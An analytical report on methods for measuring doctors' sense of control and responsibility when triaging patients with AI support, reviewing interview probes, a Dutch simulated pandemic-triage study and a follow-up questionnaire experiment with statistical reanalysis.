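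### The Critical Decision Method

Researchers often have no recording of a decision and must rely on the memory of the person who made it. In the Critical Decision Method, they interview that person about one difficult, real decision. The method came out of studies of commanders at the scene of a fire, as Klein and MacGregor (1988) describe in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*. It is now common in medicine. *The use of cognitive task analysis in clinical and health services research*, a systematic review, found it in 23 of 35 studies of how experts manage a particular clinical situation.

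Brown, Power and Gore (2024), in *Cognitive Task Analysis*, divide the interview into four "sweeps" through the same event:

1. The interviewee picks an incident in which they were the decision-maker and tells the story from start to finish.
2. The interviewer tells the story back and asks for corrections. Together they draw up a timeline and mark the turning points.
3. The interviewer returns to each turning point with prepared questions, called probes, about goals, information, alternatives and doubts.
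4. The interviewer asks "what if" questions, such as how a novice might have acted.

In one example, similar to the doctor's case, hospital consultants recalled a difficult referral to intensive care that the medical specialties had disagreed about.

### Devitt's responsibility probes

The standard probes cover how an expert reached a decision, but little about whether it felt like the expert's own. S. Kate Devitt, of the University of Queensland, proposed additional probes, called CDM-R, in a chapter on civilian harm caused by military teams of people and AI. Devitt is concerned that armed forces may put conscientious people in positions where AI largely determines a targeting decision but the operator takes the blame. Some operators might stop feeling responsible, while others might feel responsible for far more than is reasonable.

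Devitt starts from three conditions for moral responsibility: autonomy and agency over the decision, knowledge of the circumstances, and the capacity to act as one intends. Researchers already measure knowledge of the circumstances, which they call situational awareness, and Devitt recommends using those measures alongside the new probes. The answers in the right-hand column below are invented.

| Group | Representative probe | A possible answer from the doctor |
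|---|---|---|
| Decision agency | "At what decision points did you feel free to apply your own considerations?" | "Until the recommendation came up." |
| Decision capability | "Describe precisely when you no longer felt capable." | "When I had to judge whether the survival estimates were right." |
| Decision responsibility | "How did you determine who or what system was responsible at various decision points?" | "The estimates are the manufacturer's business. The choice was mine." |

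Most of the probes follow one pattern in all three groups. The interviewer asks for a general description, then asks when the feeling was present and when it was absent, what made it particularly strong, exactly when it disappeared, and which features affected it. These questions can reveal changes within a single decision. For example, the doctor may have felt free while she read the files but not after the recommendation appeared, and a single rating at the end would not show that change.

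Devitt intended the probes for use before a system is deployed. The answers should show where operators are likely to lose their sense of responsibility, what training they lack and which parts of the interface need work. Devitt says the answers may also predict how reviews of an incident would assign responsibility. That seems optimistic, because operators may feel more or less responsible than reviewers judge them to be.

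Devitt reports no trial of CDM-R, and searches have found no trial since. Researchers have long used the Critical Decision Method, but mostly to study how experts interpret a situation, so its record gives only limited support for the new probes.

The wording of the probes also needs work. The capability probes refer to "skills, knowledge and abilities", so a highly skilled doctor might say that she felt capable throughout even though she had no time to use her skills. Devitt's chapter distinguishes causal, moral, legal and role responsibility, among others, but the probes use only the word "responsible". If a doctor answered that she was responsible, an interviewer would have to ask whether she meant that she was on duty, that she might be sued, or that she blames herself.

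In *Understanding Clinician Macrocognition*, specialists in human factors and in medicine revised the interview probes about heart disease in children before a pilot interview. A trial of agency probes could begin the same way. Researchers could then give operators simulated cases in which the override stops working halfway through. If the probes work, operators who notice the change should identify when it happened.

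### An interview guide for a refused bed

The following guide is a hypothetical, untested example. It is for the doctor who accepted the AI's recommendation and so refused the older patient the intensive-care bed.

1. "Please tell me what happened, from the moment you learned that there was only one bed." (The interviewer listens, tells the story back and draws a timeline with her.)
2. "Before you saw the recommendation, which patient were you leaning towards?"
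3. "What did you look at after you saw it, and what did you make of it?"
4. "Under the hospital's rules, who could have given the bed to the older patient?"
5. "Suppose you had wanted to give the older patient the bed. What would you have had to do, step by step, in the time you had?"
6. "When did you feel free to use your own judgement, and when did you not?"
7. "How responsible do you feel for the decision? What do you mean by responsible?"
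8. "What have you learned since then that you did not know at the time?"

The question about hospital rules can establish only that the doctor was allowed to overrule the system. The step-by-step question tests whether she could have done so, because she has to describe how. She might say that she would have pressed a button and phoned the ward, which takes 30 seconds, or that she needed a signature from a second consultant, who was in the operating theatre. She had the same permission in both cases, but she could have overruled the system in two minutes only in the first.

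If a doctor says she would simply have pressed the button to reject the AI's recommendation, the interviewer should ask how she would have known it was wrong. A doctor who can reject any recommendation but cannot recognise a bad one has little practical control. Her answers are only beliefs about what would have happened. The hospital can compare them with the software's logs, which may record how often doctors reject recommendations and how long they take to do so.

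### Weaknesses and remedies

People forget parts of an incident and fill the gaps when they describe it later. To reduce this problem, the interviewer in the Critical Decision Method repeats the story and asks for corrections. Klein and MacGregor looked for incidents from the previous three months, although they found that people remembered dramatic ones well even after a year or more. A recording helps but does not solve the problem. In the study by Manojlovich and colleagues, interviews took place an average of 60 days after filming, and some physicians said they did not remember a case. The team could not tell whether physicians were recalling old thoughts or reacting to the video. An interview on the same day is better if the doctor can spare the time. Interviewers can also avoid relying on recall by discussing prepared scenarios, as *Exploring everyday work as a dynamic non-event and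 adaptations to manage safety* did with anaesthesia staff, but then the interview is not about a real decision.

Hindsight is a particular problem if the older patient died. The doctor may remember her doubts as stronger than they were, or conclude that nothing could have saved the patient and that she never had a real choice. The best remedy is to interview her before the outcome is known. If that is impossible, the interviewer can compare her account with a short note or voice recording from the time of the decision. A replay should stop at the moment she decided. For the same reason, questions about what she has learned since come last in the guide.

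She may also want to appear responsible, especially if the family has complained. "I just went along with it" could sound negligent, and "I had no choice" could sound like an excuse. Manojlovich and colleagues told physicians they were not judging their practice or competence. It also helps if the interviewer does not work for the hospital and can promise confidentiality. *Understanding capability, opportunity, and motivation for at-home COVID-19 testing in underserved populations* suggests that asking about a specific event may reduce socially expected answers.

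Brown and colleagues acknowledge that interviewees may invent reasons after the fact, but reply that the method is not meant to establish exactly what happened. This defence is fair when researchers want to know how a doctor saw her decision, but to find out whether she could really have overruled the system, they need logs, recordings or an experiment.

Thinking aloud can interrupt the decision that researchers want to study. According to Paskins and colleagues, the psychologists Ericsson and Simon consistently found that talking during a task did not change performance unless people had to give motives or reasons for their behaviour. The researcher should therefore ask the doctor to say what she is thinking, and wait until afterwards to ask "Why did you follow the AI?" To save time and avoid fatigue, participants in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*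 (2023) thought aloud only while they had AI support. With a two-minute limit, it would be wise to have a second group decide the same cases in silence and check whether the decisions differ. At a real bedside, stimulated recall is safer than thinking aloud.

Samples are usually small because each interview takes a lot of work. Brown and colleagues cite guidelines that recommend at least three to five experts, and *Insights on Public Health Professionals Non-technical Skills in an Emergency Response* states that five or six are usually enough to reach saturation, the point at which further interviews add nothing new. Even if that is true, so few interviews can show the range of experiences but not how common each one is. If four of six doctors say they could not have overruled the system, that does not show that two-thirds of all doctors are in that position. Researchers can interview people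 who differ in seniority, hospital and attitude to AI, and then use a questionnaire to put the points they raise to a larger group.

Finally, someone has to decide what the answers mean. Researchers code a transcript by giving each passage a label, such as "permission" or "practical ability". A single coder who expects doctors to feel powerless may find powerlessness everywhere. The usual remedy is for two people to code the same passages independently, compare their labels and discuss the differences. They can also calculate Cohen's kappa, which corrects their agreement for chance:

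κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the proportion of passages on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the proportion on which they would agree by chance. Suppose each coder labels 90 of 100 passages "permission" and the other 10 "practical ability", but no passage is labeled "practical ability" by both. They agree on 80 passages but would agree on about 82 by chance, so kappa is −0.11. The coders never agree that a passage is about practical ability, so they need a clearer definition of it before they can report how often doctors mentioned it.

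## What did health professionals say after triaging patients with an AI?

Seven health professionals in the Netherlands felt most in control when they made every decision and the AI only advised them. They felt no control when the AI made every decision using values they had stated beforehand. Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues interviewed them for *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (2021), after they had worked through a simulated pandemic with three simple rule-based programs. Seven interviews are too few to show how common these feelings are.

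### The simulated emergency unit

Each of the seven professionals spent about two hours with one interviewer in November 2020. The team recruited them through personal and professional networks. According to the paper's methods section, three worked in hospitals and the other four had done triage as volunteers, for example for the Red Cross. The introduction instead describes them as ambulance nurses.

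On screen, the professionals played a doctor who had to send each arriving patient to intensive care, to a general ward or home. They could see the patient's age, profession, marital status, symptoms and general fitness. There were too few beds, and patients got worse while they waited. The team arranged the order of arrival so that patients would compete for the last bed. It gave the professionals guidelines based on real Dutch ones, and told them to follow their own values wherever the guidelines gave no answer or seemed inappropriate.

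The professionals gave the simulated triage an average of 76 out of 100 for how well it matched their own idea of triage, and they rated the realism of the pressures about as highly. Two thought that patients arrived too fast. The professionals answered these questions after a first round without any AI, so the ratings don't measure how realistic the AI was.

### Three ways to share the decisions

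The professionals triaged sets of 16 fictitious patients, first alone and then under three designs, although technical problems kept one professional from trying the divided-work design. Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues had proposed the designs in *Allocation of moral decision-making in human-agent teams* (2020).

| Design | Who decides | What the AI does | What the person can change during the round |
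|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | The person, in every case | Shows the chance of survival with each kind of care and recommends one | Everything |
| Divided-work | The person and the AI each decide some cases | Proposes who takes which patient, then decides its own cases | Who takes which patient |
| Pre-instructed | The AI, in every case | Applies values that the person stated beforehand | Nothing |

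The AI's advice was based on the choices of ten people without expertise, who had picked a kind of care for each of the 16 patients as if there were no shortage of beds. The AI recommended the most frequent choice for each patient, or the next most frequent if no such bed was free, without comparing one patient's claim to a bed with another's.

In the other two designs, the AI gave each patient a score:

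Score = base score + adjustment for stated values

The base score was 3 for severe symptoms, 2 for average and 1 for mild. The adjustment came from four multiple-choice questions on whether age, profession, gender or having children should affect priority. Each time the professional gave a group priority, its members gained 0.25 points and everyone else lost 0.25. Answering "No priority" left the score unchanged. Patients with at least 2.5 points went to intensive care, those with at least 1.5 but less than 2.5 went to the ward, and the rest went home.

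Take the doctor with one free bed, and suppose that she gives priority to people under 60, to medical staff and to parents, but not to either gender. Her older patient is 70, severely ill, a retired teacher and childless:

Score = 3 − 0.25 − 0.25 + 0 − 0.25 = 2.25

The AI sends this patient to the ward, even if an intensive-care bed is free. If the doctor had answered "no priority" to the question about children, the score would have been 2.5 and the patient would have gone to intensive care. A 48-year-old nurse with children and only average symptoms scores 2.75 and gets an intensive-care bed. The doctor may have meant her answers as tie-breakers between equally ill patients, but in the formula they can outweigh how ill a patient is. She could not say how much each factor should count, and the formula did not include fitness.

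The divided-work design was meant to leave morally difficult choices to the person. The AI handed over two patients when they had the same score and there was only one bed. Suppose the doctor has two severely ill patients and has given priority only to people under 60, so the younger patient scores 3.25 and the older one 2.75. Because the scores differ, the AI would not hand her the choice under this rule, although it is the kind of dilemma the design was meant to reserve for her. She could take the patients back, but only if she noticed in time. The pre-instructed AI settled ties by giving the bed to whichever patient came first.

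### Eight statements to start a conversation

After each round with the AI, the professionals rated eight statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In substance, the statements were:

1. I found it hard to keep an overview of patients and resources.
2. I felt time pressure when I made decisions.
3. I felt responsible for the patients' well-being.
4. The medical and ethical guidelines I had to work with were inconclusive.
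5. I made decisions that I would not want to make in real life.
6. Some of my decisions made me uncomfortable.
7. My decisions for patients mostly divided the care well.
8. My decisions mostly divided the care well across all patients.

None of the eight statements contains the word "control". Those on overview and time pressure are about conditions for control, those on reluctance and discomfort come closer to moral load, and the last two are about results. None addresses whether the person could have overruled the AI. Averaging the eight ratings would make little sense, because agreeing with some statements suggests more control and agreeing with others suggests less.

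Van der Waa and colleagues used the ratings to prompt questions in a semi-structured interview, where someone who rated the overview as poor could explain what had gone wrong. They also asked the professionals to think aloud as they worked. They did not intend the statements as a scale, so the statements only had to start a discussion. Even so, most of them fit the pre-instructed design badly, because they refer to "my decisions" and the person made none in that design. The paper reports no ratings of control for the round without AI, so it cannot show whether any of the designs made people feel more or less in control than they did alone.

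### Direct influence felt like control

Under the advice design, the professionals found the work difficult and strenuous but generally said they had adequate control. Most said they could cope with the time pressure and that the survival figures helped. One liked that the AI did the calculations while "I as a human could make the actual moral decision". All the professionals thought their decisions had followed the guidelines and matched their own values.

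Reactions to the divided-work design were more mixed. Everyone valued being able to take a patient back from the AI and said that this contributed to their feeling of control, though the paper does not report how often anyone did it. The professionals also found working this way faster, and one deliberately left patients with the AI so that they would get care sooner.

Five health professionals reported trouble keeping track of patients and beds. Although they had delegated some decisions to the AI, they felt they had to watch its patients as well as their own, because both groups drew on the same beds. A professional might be saving the last intensive-care bed for someone, only to find that the AI had filled it. Two others felt no such pressure, since they had seen the AI act in line with their stated values and relied on it. That makes seven people, but only six took part in this round,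 so at least one of these counts must be wrong.

None of the professionals liked the pre-instructed design. All of them said that being unable to overrule the AI made them uncomfortable, and one did not see it as teamwork because they had no part in the decisions. Two did say that the AI had followed their stated values, and three said they understood its reasoning, although one of the three did not always agree with its decisions. But none of them felt that the four questions let them exercise control, either in this round or in the divided-work round.

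This is the study's most striking result because it distinguishes between an AI following a person's values and that person feeling in control. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, a system can respond to human reasons that someone supplied in advance, but these professionals also wanted to be able to step in.

The result is weaker evidence against pre-instruction in general. In van der Waa and colleagues' design, people watch the AI at work and then revise their instructions before the next round. In the experiment, the health professionals stated their values once, before the divided-work round, and could not revise them. Four multiple-choice questions are also a crude way to tell an AI who should get a bed. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) used similar questions in a follow-up experiment and concluded that the questions had not prompted deep enough reflection.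 A doctor who could test her answers on sample patients, see the retired teacher go to the ward and correct the rule might feel differently. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest something similar, an explanation that simulates how the AI would behave under a given instruction.

They also conclude that people feel in control when they can quickly see the effects of what they do. That may be right, but the pre-instructed design differed from the others in more than delay. It also removed the override and left the person with no cases to decide, and the professionals complained mainly about the override. A better test would be to give the pre-instructed AI an override button and change nothing else. The paper also concludes that people felt more in control the more they felt they were collaborating with the AI, but this does not fit its results. The professionals reported the most control under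 the advice design, where they felt supported by the AI rather than in collaboration with it.

### Which design did they prefer?

The paper gives three different figures for how many of the seven health professionals preferred the advice design. It states that three preferred it and two wanted to combine it with divided work, later that five ranked it first, and elsewhere that all seven preferred it. The first two figures are compatible if the two who wanted a combination ranked advice first. The figure of seven cannot be right, because one professional favoured the pre-instructed design, on condition that the person could overrule the AI. The other six ranked that design last. Five of seven seems the most defensible figure, though the ranking presumably includes someone who had never tried the divided-work design.

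Everyone also did the rounds in the same order, first alone, then with AI advice, then dividing the work with the AI, and finally with the pre-instructed AI. By the last round, most had worked through 48 patients and spent three rounds making decisions themselves. Some of their discomfort may have come from fatigue, or from giving up a role they had grown used to. Someone who started with the pre-instructed AI might have minded it less. Practice is a less likely explanation, since it should have made it easier to keep an overview in the divided-work round, and the professionals reported the opposite. Van den Bosch and colleagues later randomised the order of the three designs.

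The order of the rounds matters less for the strongest contrast, because fatigue is not needed to explain why people object that they cannot overrule a system when they in fact cannot. The finer comparison between advice and divided work is much less secure. Those two rounds also differed in what the screen showed, and five professionals said they missed the survival figures once they were no longer shown.

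### Responsibility for one's own decisions

The paper compares averages for only one of the eight statements, statement 3 on felt responsibility. The mean was 4.58 under the advice design and 4.16 under the divided-work design, which van der Waa and colleagues describe as slightly less responsibility.

The difference is small. Under the advice design, four people chose 5 and three chose 4. If six people answered after the divided-work round, their ratings must have added up to 25. The same six people's ratings in the previous round added up to 27 or 28, depending on whether the person who dropped out had chosen 5 or 4. The total therefore fell by two or three points across six people, and both means are above 4.

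The interviews provide better evidence than the ratings. In the interviews, the professionals said they felt responsible for the decisions they had made themselves, but not for those the AI had made. The ratings could not have shown this, because the statement being rated refers to "the well-being of patients" without specifying whose patients. A professional could have answered 5 while thinking only of her own half of the patients. The paper gives no mean for the pre-instructed design, but reports that people felt least responsible with that design.

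Van der Waa and colleagues conclude from this that people who do not feel responsible for what an AI decides will lack the motivation to supervise it, even if their job makes them answerable for the result. In the pre-instructed round, four professionals said they felt little motivation to supervise. But they attributed this to stress and the loss of overview at that pace, so a slower stream of patients might have helped as much as a stronger sense of responsibility.

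### Advice that changed their minds

Professionals took the AI's advice as confirmation when it matched what they already thought, and many took disagreement as a sign to change their decision. The advice reflected the choices of ten laypeople who had not had to consider any shortage, but the professionals assumed that it reflected what doctors in general would do. One remarked that "all those other doctors probably know best".

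So in the design where the professionals felt most in control, some of them gave up their own judgement for advice that did not deserve such deference. Van der Waa and colleagues see this as a possible automation bias. The professionals had formal authority throughout and could reject any recommendation. We don't know how much influence they kept, because the paper does not report how many decisions they changed or whether the changes were for the better.

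Telling the professionals where the advice came from might not have prevented this. In *Do as AI say*, a study of diagnostic advice, physicians often failed to dismiss inaccurate advice, whether it supposedly came from an AI or a human. *Resilience Towards Bias in Artificial Agents*, a thesis with a similar pandemic triage task, found that people who received an AI's advice without explanations did not resist the influence of a biased AI.

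The professionals liked the survival figures, which suggests that an AI could show the figures without making a recommendation. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), on decision support in time-critical medical events, cites earlier research suggesting that information without a recommendation may leave people more agency. *Just Following AI Orders* offers some experimental support. In that study, clinicians and laypeople decided whether to send medical help or the police to mental health emergencies. A biased AI swayed both groups when it recommended what to do, but they kept to their original, unbiased decisions when it only flagged a description of the case. With this approach, the doctor would see both patients' chances of survival and no suggested choice, though she would still depend on the estimates being right.

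### Explanations under time pressure

The AI could explain its output by showing its confidence, the patient features that had counted most, or why it had selected one kind of care over another. For the advice design, the team had written these explanations in advance from the laypeople's ratings, for example by listing the five features the laypeople mentioned most. The programs for the other two designs generated theirs during the round.

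The professionals hardly used the AI's explanations. "All that text took too much time to read," one said of the advice round, and another ignored the explanations because he thought the AI represented other doctors. In the divided-work round, two people left patients to the AI without reading its reasons because that would have taken too long. In the pre-instructed round, one calculated that reading a single explanation meant missing three other patients. Five did read some explanations in that round, two only when they disagreed with a decision and three out of general curiosity.

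Afterwards, everyone called the explanations useful. Their average usefulness rating for the advice design was 3.38 out of 5, slightly above neutral, and they gave it while looking at screenshots, with no patients waiting. Such a rating shows that people like the idea of an explanation or could imagine using it, but it is poor evidence that the explanation helped them control anything during the round.

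The method may have made the problem worse, because the interviewer asked people to think aloud and, where needed, explain their actions while they triaged, which may have left them little attention for reading. The study also relied on people's own accounts of what they had read. Eye tracking is a more direct way to find out whether people read an explanation. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, physicians wore glasses that recorded where they looked while they decided on treatment for simulated sepsis patients.

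A larger experiment found a similar gap between liking explanations and acting on them. Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023), in *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, had 32 physicians in Vienna judge the records of 59 real, critically ill patients within four hours. For each patient, the physician estimated the chance of survival in intensive care, saw an AI's estimate and then gave a second one. The team calculated how far the physician had moved towards the AI:

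Weight on advice = (first estimate − second estimate) / (first estimate − advice)

A physician who first says 40 per cent, sees an estimate of 70 and moves to 50 has a weight on advice of one third, which was about the median in the experiment. In 30 per cent of cases, the physicians did not change their estimate. The median weight was 0.31 with an explanation and 0.35 without one, which was not a significant difference. But when the team later asked how much they had trusted each system, the physicians who remembered gave a median of 7 out of 10 to the one with explanations and 4 to the other.

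Both systems had shown the same estimates, so better advice can't explain the extra trust. This result calls for caution because the team asked the question at least seven months after the sessions, and because the explanations contained made-up factors and random values, which some physicians questioned. Sound explanations might have had more effect on the decisions.

Several of the Dutch professionals asked for pictures instead of text. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) measured how long people took over a second decision after seeing an AI's suggestion. Compared with no explanation, they took 4 times as long with a text, 3.2 times with a bar chart and 1.9 times with highlighted features. Highlighting might therefore suit a doctor with two minutes, while a chart would save her little time over text. People also took about half as long when the AI agreed with them as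 when it disagreed, so a mistake that the doctor and the AI both made would get the least scrutiny. This fits with the two professionals who looked for reasons only when they disagreed with the AI.

Explanations can also increase reliance without improving decisions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model made people rely more on an AI, but largely when the AI was wrong, and their decisions became no more accurate overall.

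The rules behind the 2021 programs fit into a few lines, and the professionals had supplied part of them by answering four questions. Two of the professionals could tell from watching the AI that it was doing what they had asked. Doctors can seldom check current systems this way. According to the review *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care*, deep-learning models in this field are largely black boxes that give predictions without showing the reasoning behind them. A doctor who delegates bed decisions to such a model may find it harder to follow than these professionals did, or may trust it more because it performs better. We can't learn which from the interviews, because none of the professionals worked with such a system.

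## Did the triage questionnaire detect differences in control?

The questionnaire detected no difference in felt control between the three team designs, but it did detect a difference in moral load. Van den Bosch and colleagues report this experiment in *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming* (2025). They ran it in February 2021, three months after the interviews with the health professionals, and used almost the same eight statements that Van der Waa and colleagues had used only as prompts in those interviews. They combined four of the statements into a score for moral load and the other four into a score for control.

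### The experiment

The 21 participants were 27 years old on average, highly educated and comfortable with technology. The team excluded anyone who worked in or studied medicine to keep the group uniform. Participants triaged four sets of 16 patients in the same simulated emergency unit, which had three intensive-care beds and six ward beds. At the time, people in the Netherlands feared that hospitals would soon have to declare "code black", meaning they could no longer give every patient normal care. The team assumed that the public debate about this would help participants take the simulated choices seriously.

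Participants first did a round alone, then worked under the advice, divided-work and pre-instructed designs in random order. This time the team warned them that the AI's advice was based on early data and could contain errors. The AI in the divided-work design also left more of the hard choices to the person, doing so when two patients' scores were within half a point of each other. The earlier version did this only for exact ties.

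Each design had its own set of 16 patients, which was the same for all participants, so every comparison between designs is also a comparison between patient sets. The team tried to make the four sets similar, but if the patients in one set were easier to place, the design used with them would look better than it was. Random order does not solve this problem, but rotating the sets among the designs would have.

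### Subjective, normative and moral control

Van den Bosch and colleagues divide meaningful human control into three components and propose a measure for each.

| Component | Meaning | How the team scored it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective control | The operator experiences control over the team of person and AI. | Ratings of four statements, and contentment with four earlier decisions | No significant difference on either |
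| Normative control | The operator can make the team comply with guidelines from an outside authority. | Share of decisions that a medical expert considered compliant | 54 per cent overall, highest under the divided-work design |
| Moral control | The operator can make the team act on the operator's own values. | +1, 0 or −1 per decision, depending on its fit with values stated beforehand | Close to zero in every round |

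Their main argument for using all three is that guidelines rarely settle every case. If the guidelines favour younger patients and fitter ones, they don't determine whether a fit older patient should come before an unfit younger one. The operator must then rely on personal values, and a compliance score can't show whether the team acted on those values.

The doctor with one intensive-care bed could have one component of control without another. She might feel fully in control while accepting advice that breaches her hospital's guidelines. Or the software might follow the guidelines exactly but give the bed to the younger patient when she believes the sicker patient should have it. A single control score would hide both problems, so it makes sense to measure the components separately. Van den Bosch and colleagues call the three components complementary but not complete. They do not report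 how the three scores correlated, so there is no direct evidence of how much each adds to the others.

The components are also less clearly separated in practice than in theory. In 2021, van der Waa and colleagues suggested measuring compliance with moral values by asking people whether they found the team's behaviour ethically appropriate. The question about contentment in the new experiment is similar, but it counts towards subjective control.

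### Ratings of felt control and contentment

The team compared the ratings with a Friedman test, which ranks each person's ratings across the rounds and checks whether some rounds rank consistently higher than others. For felt control, the test gave a chi-square of 6.17 with 3 degrees of freedom. If the four rounds did not differ, a value at least this large would occur about 10 per cent of the time (p ≈ 0.10), which is above the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance. The test included 19 participants, and the paper does not explain why two are missing.

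The team showed participants four randomly chosen patients from the round they had just finished and asked how content they were with each decision. Average contentment was lowest under the pre-instructed design, but differences this large could easily arise by chance (chi-square 3.74, p ≈ 0.29).

Van den Bosch and colleagues still conclude that participants felt in control, because the ratings suggested that people had a fairly good overview and did not feel too much time pressure. This surprised the team, since the same people had rated the task as difficult, and some had told the experiment leader they worried about whether they had done the right thing. The team also cites the average contentment score of 3.1 as a sign of felt control, but that is barely above the middle of a five-point scale. Contentment is also a poor measure of control. The doctor could be content with a choice the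 AI made without her, or be unhappy about a choice she made freely, because there was only one bed.

### What the four control statements ask

The control score combined the statements on overview and time pressure with the two on how well the participant's decisions distributed care. As in 2021, none of these statements is about control itself. Participants could not change any decision under the pre-instructed design, so answers to a direct question about control should have been very different from those under the advice design. Similar answers would also have been an important finding.

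Combining the four ratings creates a second problem, because the two kinds of statement can move in opposite directions. Suppose a participant rates each statement from 1 to 5, with the overview and time pressure ratings reversed so that a higher number always means more control. Under the advice design, she is rushed but pleased with her allocation, and scores 2, 2, 4 and 4. Under the pre-instructed design, the AI does the work, so she is relaxed but dislikes the allocation, and scores 4, 4, 2 and 2. Her average is 3 under both designs. The paper does not report results for each statement or say how consistently people answered them, so readers cannot tell whether opposite changes cancelled out in this way.

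Van den Bosch and colleagues recognise part of the problem, pointing out that someone who felt no control over the AI could still agree that care was well distributed among all patients because the beds went to suitable people. Participants may also have rated only the decisions they made personally and left out the AI's. The other statement about the distribution of care has the same two weaknesses. Even a significant difference on these items would have been hard to interpret as a difference in felt control.

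### How large an effect could 19 people reveal?

A non-significant result can mean that there is no difference or that the study was too small to find it. In an example that Peres (2025) gives in *Effect sizes for nonparametric tests*, the same difference in blood sugar has a p-value of 0.278 with 10 people per group and 0.014 with 50. Peres therefore recommends reporting the size of an effect as well. For a Friedman test, the usual measure is Kendall's W:

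W = χ² / (N(k − 1))

Here N is the number of people and k is the number of rounds. W is 0 if the rounds have the same average rank and 1 if everyone ranks them in the same order. For felt control, W is 6.17 / (19 × 3), or about 0.11. The table gives this calculation for all five ratings, with recalculated p-values beside the published ones.

| Rating | People | Rounds | Chi-square | p in the paper | p recalculated | W |
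|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt control | 19 | 4 | 6.17 | Not significant | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Contentment | 21 | 4 | 3.74 | Not significant | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| Moral load | 19 | 4 | 9.44 | Below 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Liking the task | 21 | 3 | 10.3 | Below 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.25 |
| Believability | 21 | 3 | 9.46 | Below 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.23 |

Two published p-values do not match their chi-square values. With 2 degrees of freedom, a chi-square of 10.3 for liking gives a p-value of about 0.006, and 9.46 for believability gives about 0.009. Both results are still significant at the usual level, so the conclusions do not change, but the evidence is weaker than reported.

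Some researchers call W small from 0.1, medium from 0.3 and large from 0.5, though Peres notes that there is no consensus on these limits. By that standard, none of the five effects reaches medium size. Only the effect on moral load was statistically significant, but the effect on felt control was not much smaller. The difference in significance is therefore weak evidence that the designs affected moral load but not felt control.

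The textbook chapter *Sample Size Justification* recommends working out the smallest effect that could be significant with a given test and sample. With four rounds, chi-square has to reach 7.81 for a significant result, which for 19 people means an observed W of at least 0.14. To have an 80 per cent chance of a significant result, the true W has to be about 0.19.

This number is easier to understand as a share of comparisons. Suppose that the pre-instructed design really does reduce felt control and that the other three rounds are equal. Let s be how often people rate another round above the pre-instructed one when the two are compared. If there are no ties, then:

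W = 2.4 × (s − 0.5)²

A W of 0.19 corresponds to an s of about 78 per cent, so the experiment had a good chance of detecting a drop in felt control only if the drop appeared in nearly four out of five comparisons. If it appeared in 70 per cent, the chance of a significant result was only about one half. To raise that chance to 80 per cent, the team would have needed roughly 38 people, or about 150 if the drop appeared in only 60 per cent of comparisons. These figures are rough because they rely on a large-sample approximation, and ties between ratings would change them. The experiment is therefore some evidence against a loss of control, as measured by these four statements, that almost everyone feels, but very little evidence against a more modest one.

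### Moral load and the claim of sensitivity

The moral load score came from the other four statements, which covered responsibility, inconclusive guidelines, reluctance and discomfort. The average score was lower under the pre-instructed design than in each of the other three rounds, which did not differ detectably from one another.

Four rounds give six pairs to compare, and testing more pairs makes it more likely that one will look different by chance. A common correction divides the 5 per cent significance threshold by six, to about 0.008. After that correction, the pre-instructed design would still differ significantly from the advice and divided-work designs (p ≈ 0.004 for both), but no longer from working alone (p ≈ 0.013).

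The meaning of the lower load is less clear. Three of the four statements are about the participant's own choices, so anyone who took them literally had to disagree under the pre-instructed design. The fourth is about responsibility, and a lower rating there is not necessarily good. A doctor might report less moral load because the AI spares her some agonising choices, which the hospital may welcome, or because she no longer regards the patients as her concern, which would be a problem for supervision. The paper gives only the combined score, which does not distinguish between the two.

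Van den Bosch and colleagues nevertheless say in their abstract that their measures are "sufficiently sensitive" to detect effects of team design on meaningful human control. In their conclusion, they make this claim specifically for the measures of subjective control. As evidence, they write that people found the pre-instructed design less believable, less engaging and less morally charging, and were more likely to be discontented with its decisions.

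None of this supports the claim about subjective control. The paper's methods section lists liking, believability and moral load under participants' perception of the task, separately from subjective control. The point about discontent rests on the contentment scores, which did not differ significantly. Neither of the two measures the team assigned to subjective control distinguished the designs.

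The abstract also states that participants could exercise more control when the AI advised them or shared the work. This is true because the team built the designs so that participants could intervene in those two but not in the third. This known difference makes the experiment a useful test of the questionnaire. A sensitive measure of felt control should have detected it, unless participants felt just as much in control when they could not intervene.

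### Guideline compliance as a measure of control

To score normative control, the team asked an ambulance nurse with more than 20 years of experience to judge whether intensive care, the ward and home treatment would each comply with the guidelines for each of the 64 patients. He made these 192 judgements in a three-hour session. The compliance score was the share of a participant's 16 decisions that matched the nurse's judgements.

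Compliance was highest under the divided-work design, followed by the advice design and then the pre-instructed design. It was lowest when participants worked alone, though not significantly lower than under the pre-instructed design.

Full compliance with the guidelines was often impossible, so the overall average of 54 per cent is less poor than it sounds. Suppose the expert accepted only intensive care for seven of the 16 patients in a set. With three intensive-care beds and none becoming free, at least four decisions would breach the guidelines whatever the participant did, so the best possible score would be 75 per cent. The paper does not report the best possible score for any set. If it differed between the sets, the designs did not have the same chance of a good score.

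The nurse also judged each patient separately, without knowing how many beds were free. A participant might send a severely ill but fairly fit patient to the ward to keep the last intensive-care bed for someone in greater danger. This could save a life, but the score may count it as a breach. Van den Bosch and colleagues write that many participants developed such strategies, but later concede that their design cannot show whether anyone used this one or whether it worked. They suggest asking more than one expert to judge each decision in context, which would take more work.

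A more basic objection is that participants had the lowest compliance score in the round without AI, when they decided every case themselves. That score was not significantly different from the one under the design in which they could not intervene at all. If compliance measured control, people would have had about as little control when they made every decision as when they made none. The score more plausibly measures how well the team performed. Everyone worked alone first, so lack of practice may also have lowered the score for that round.

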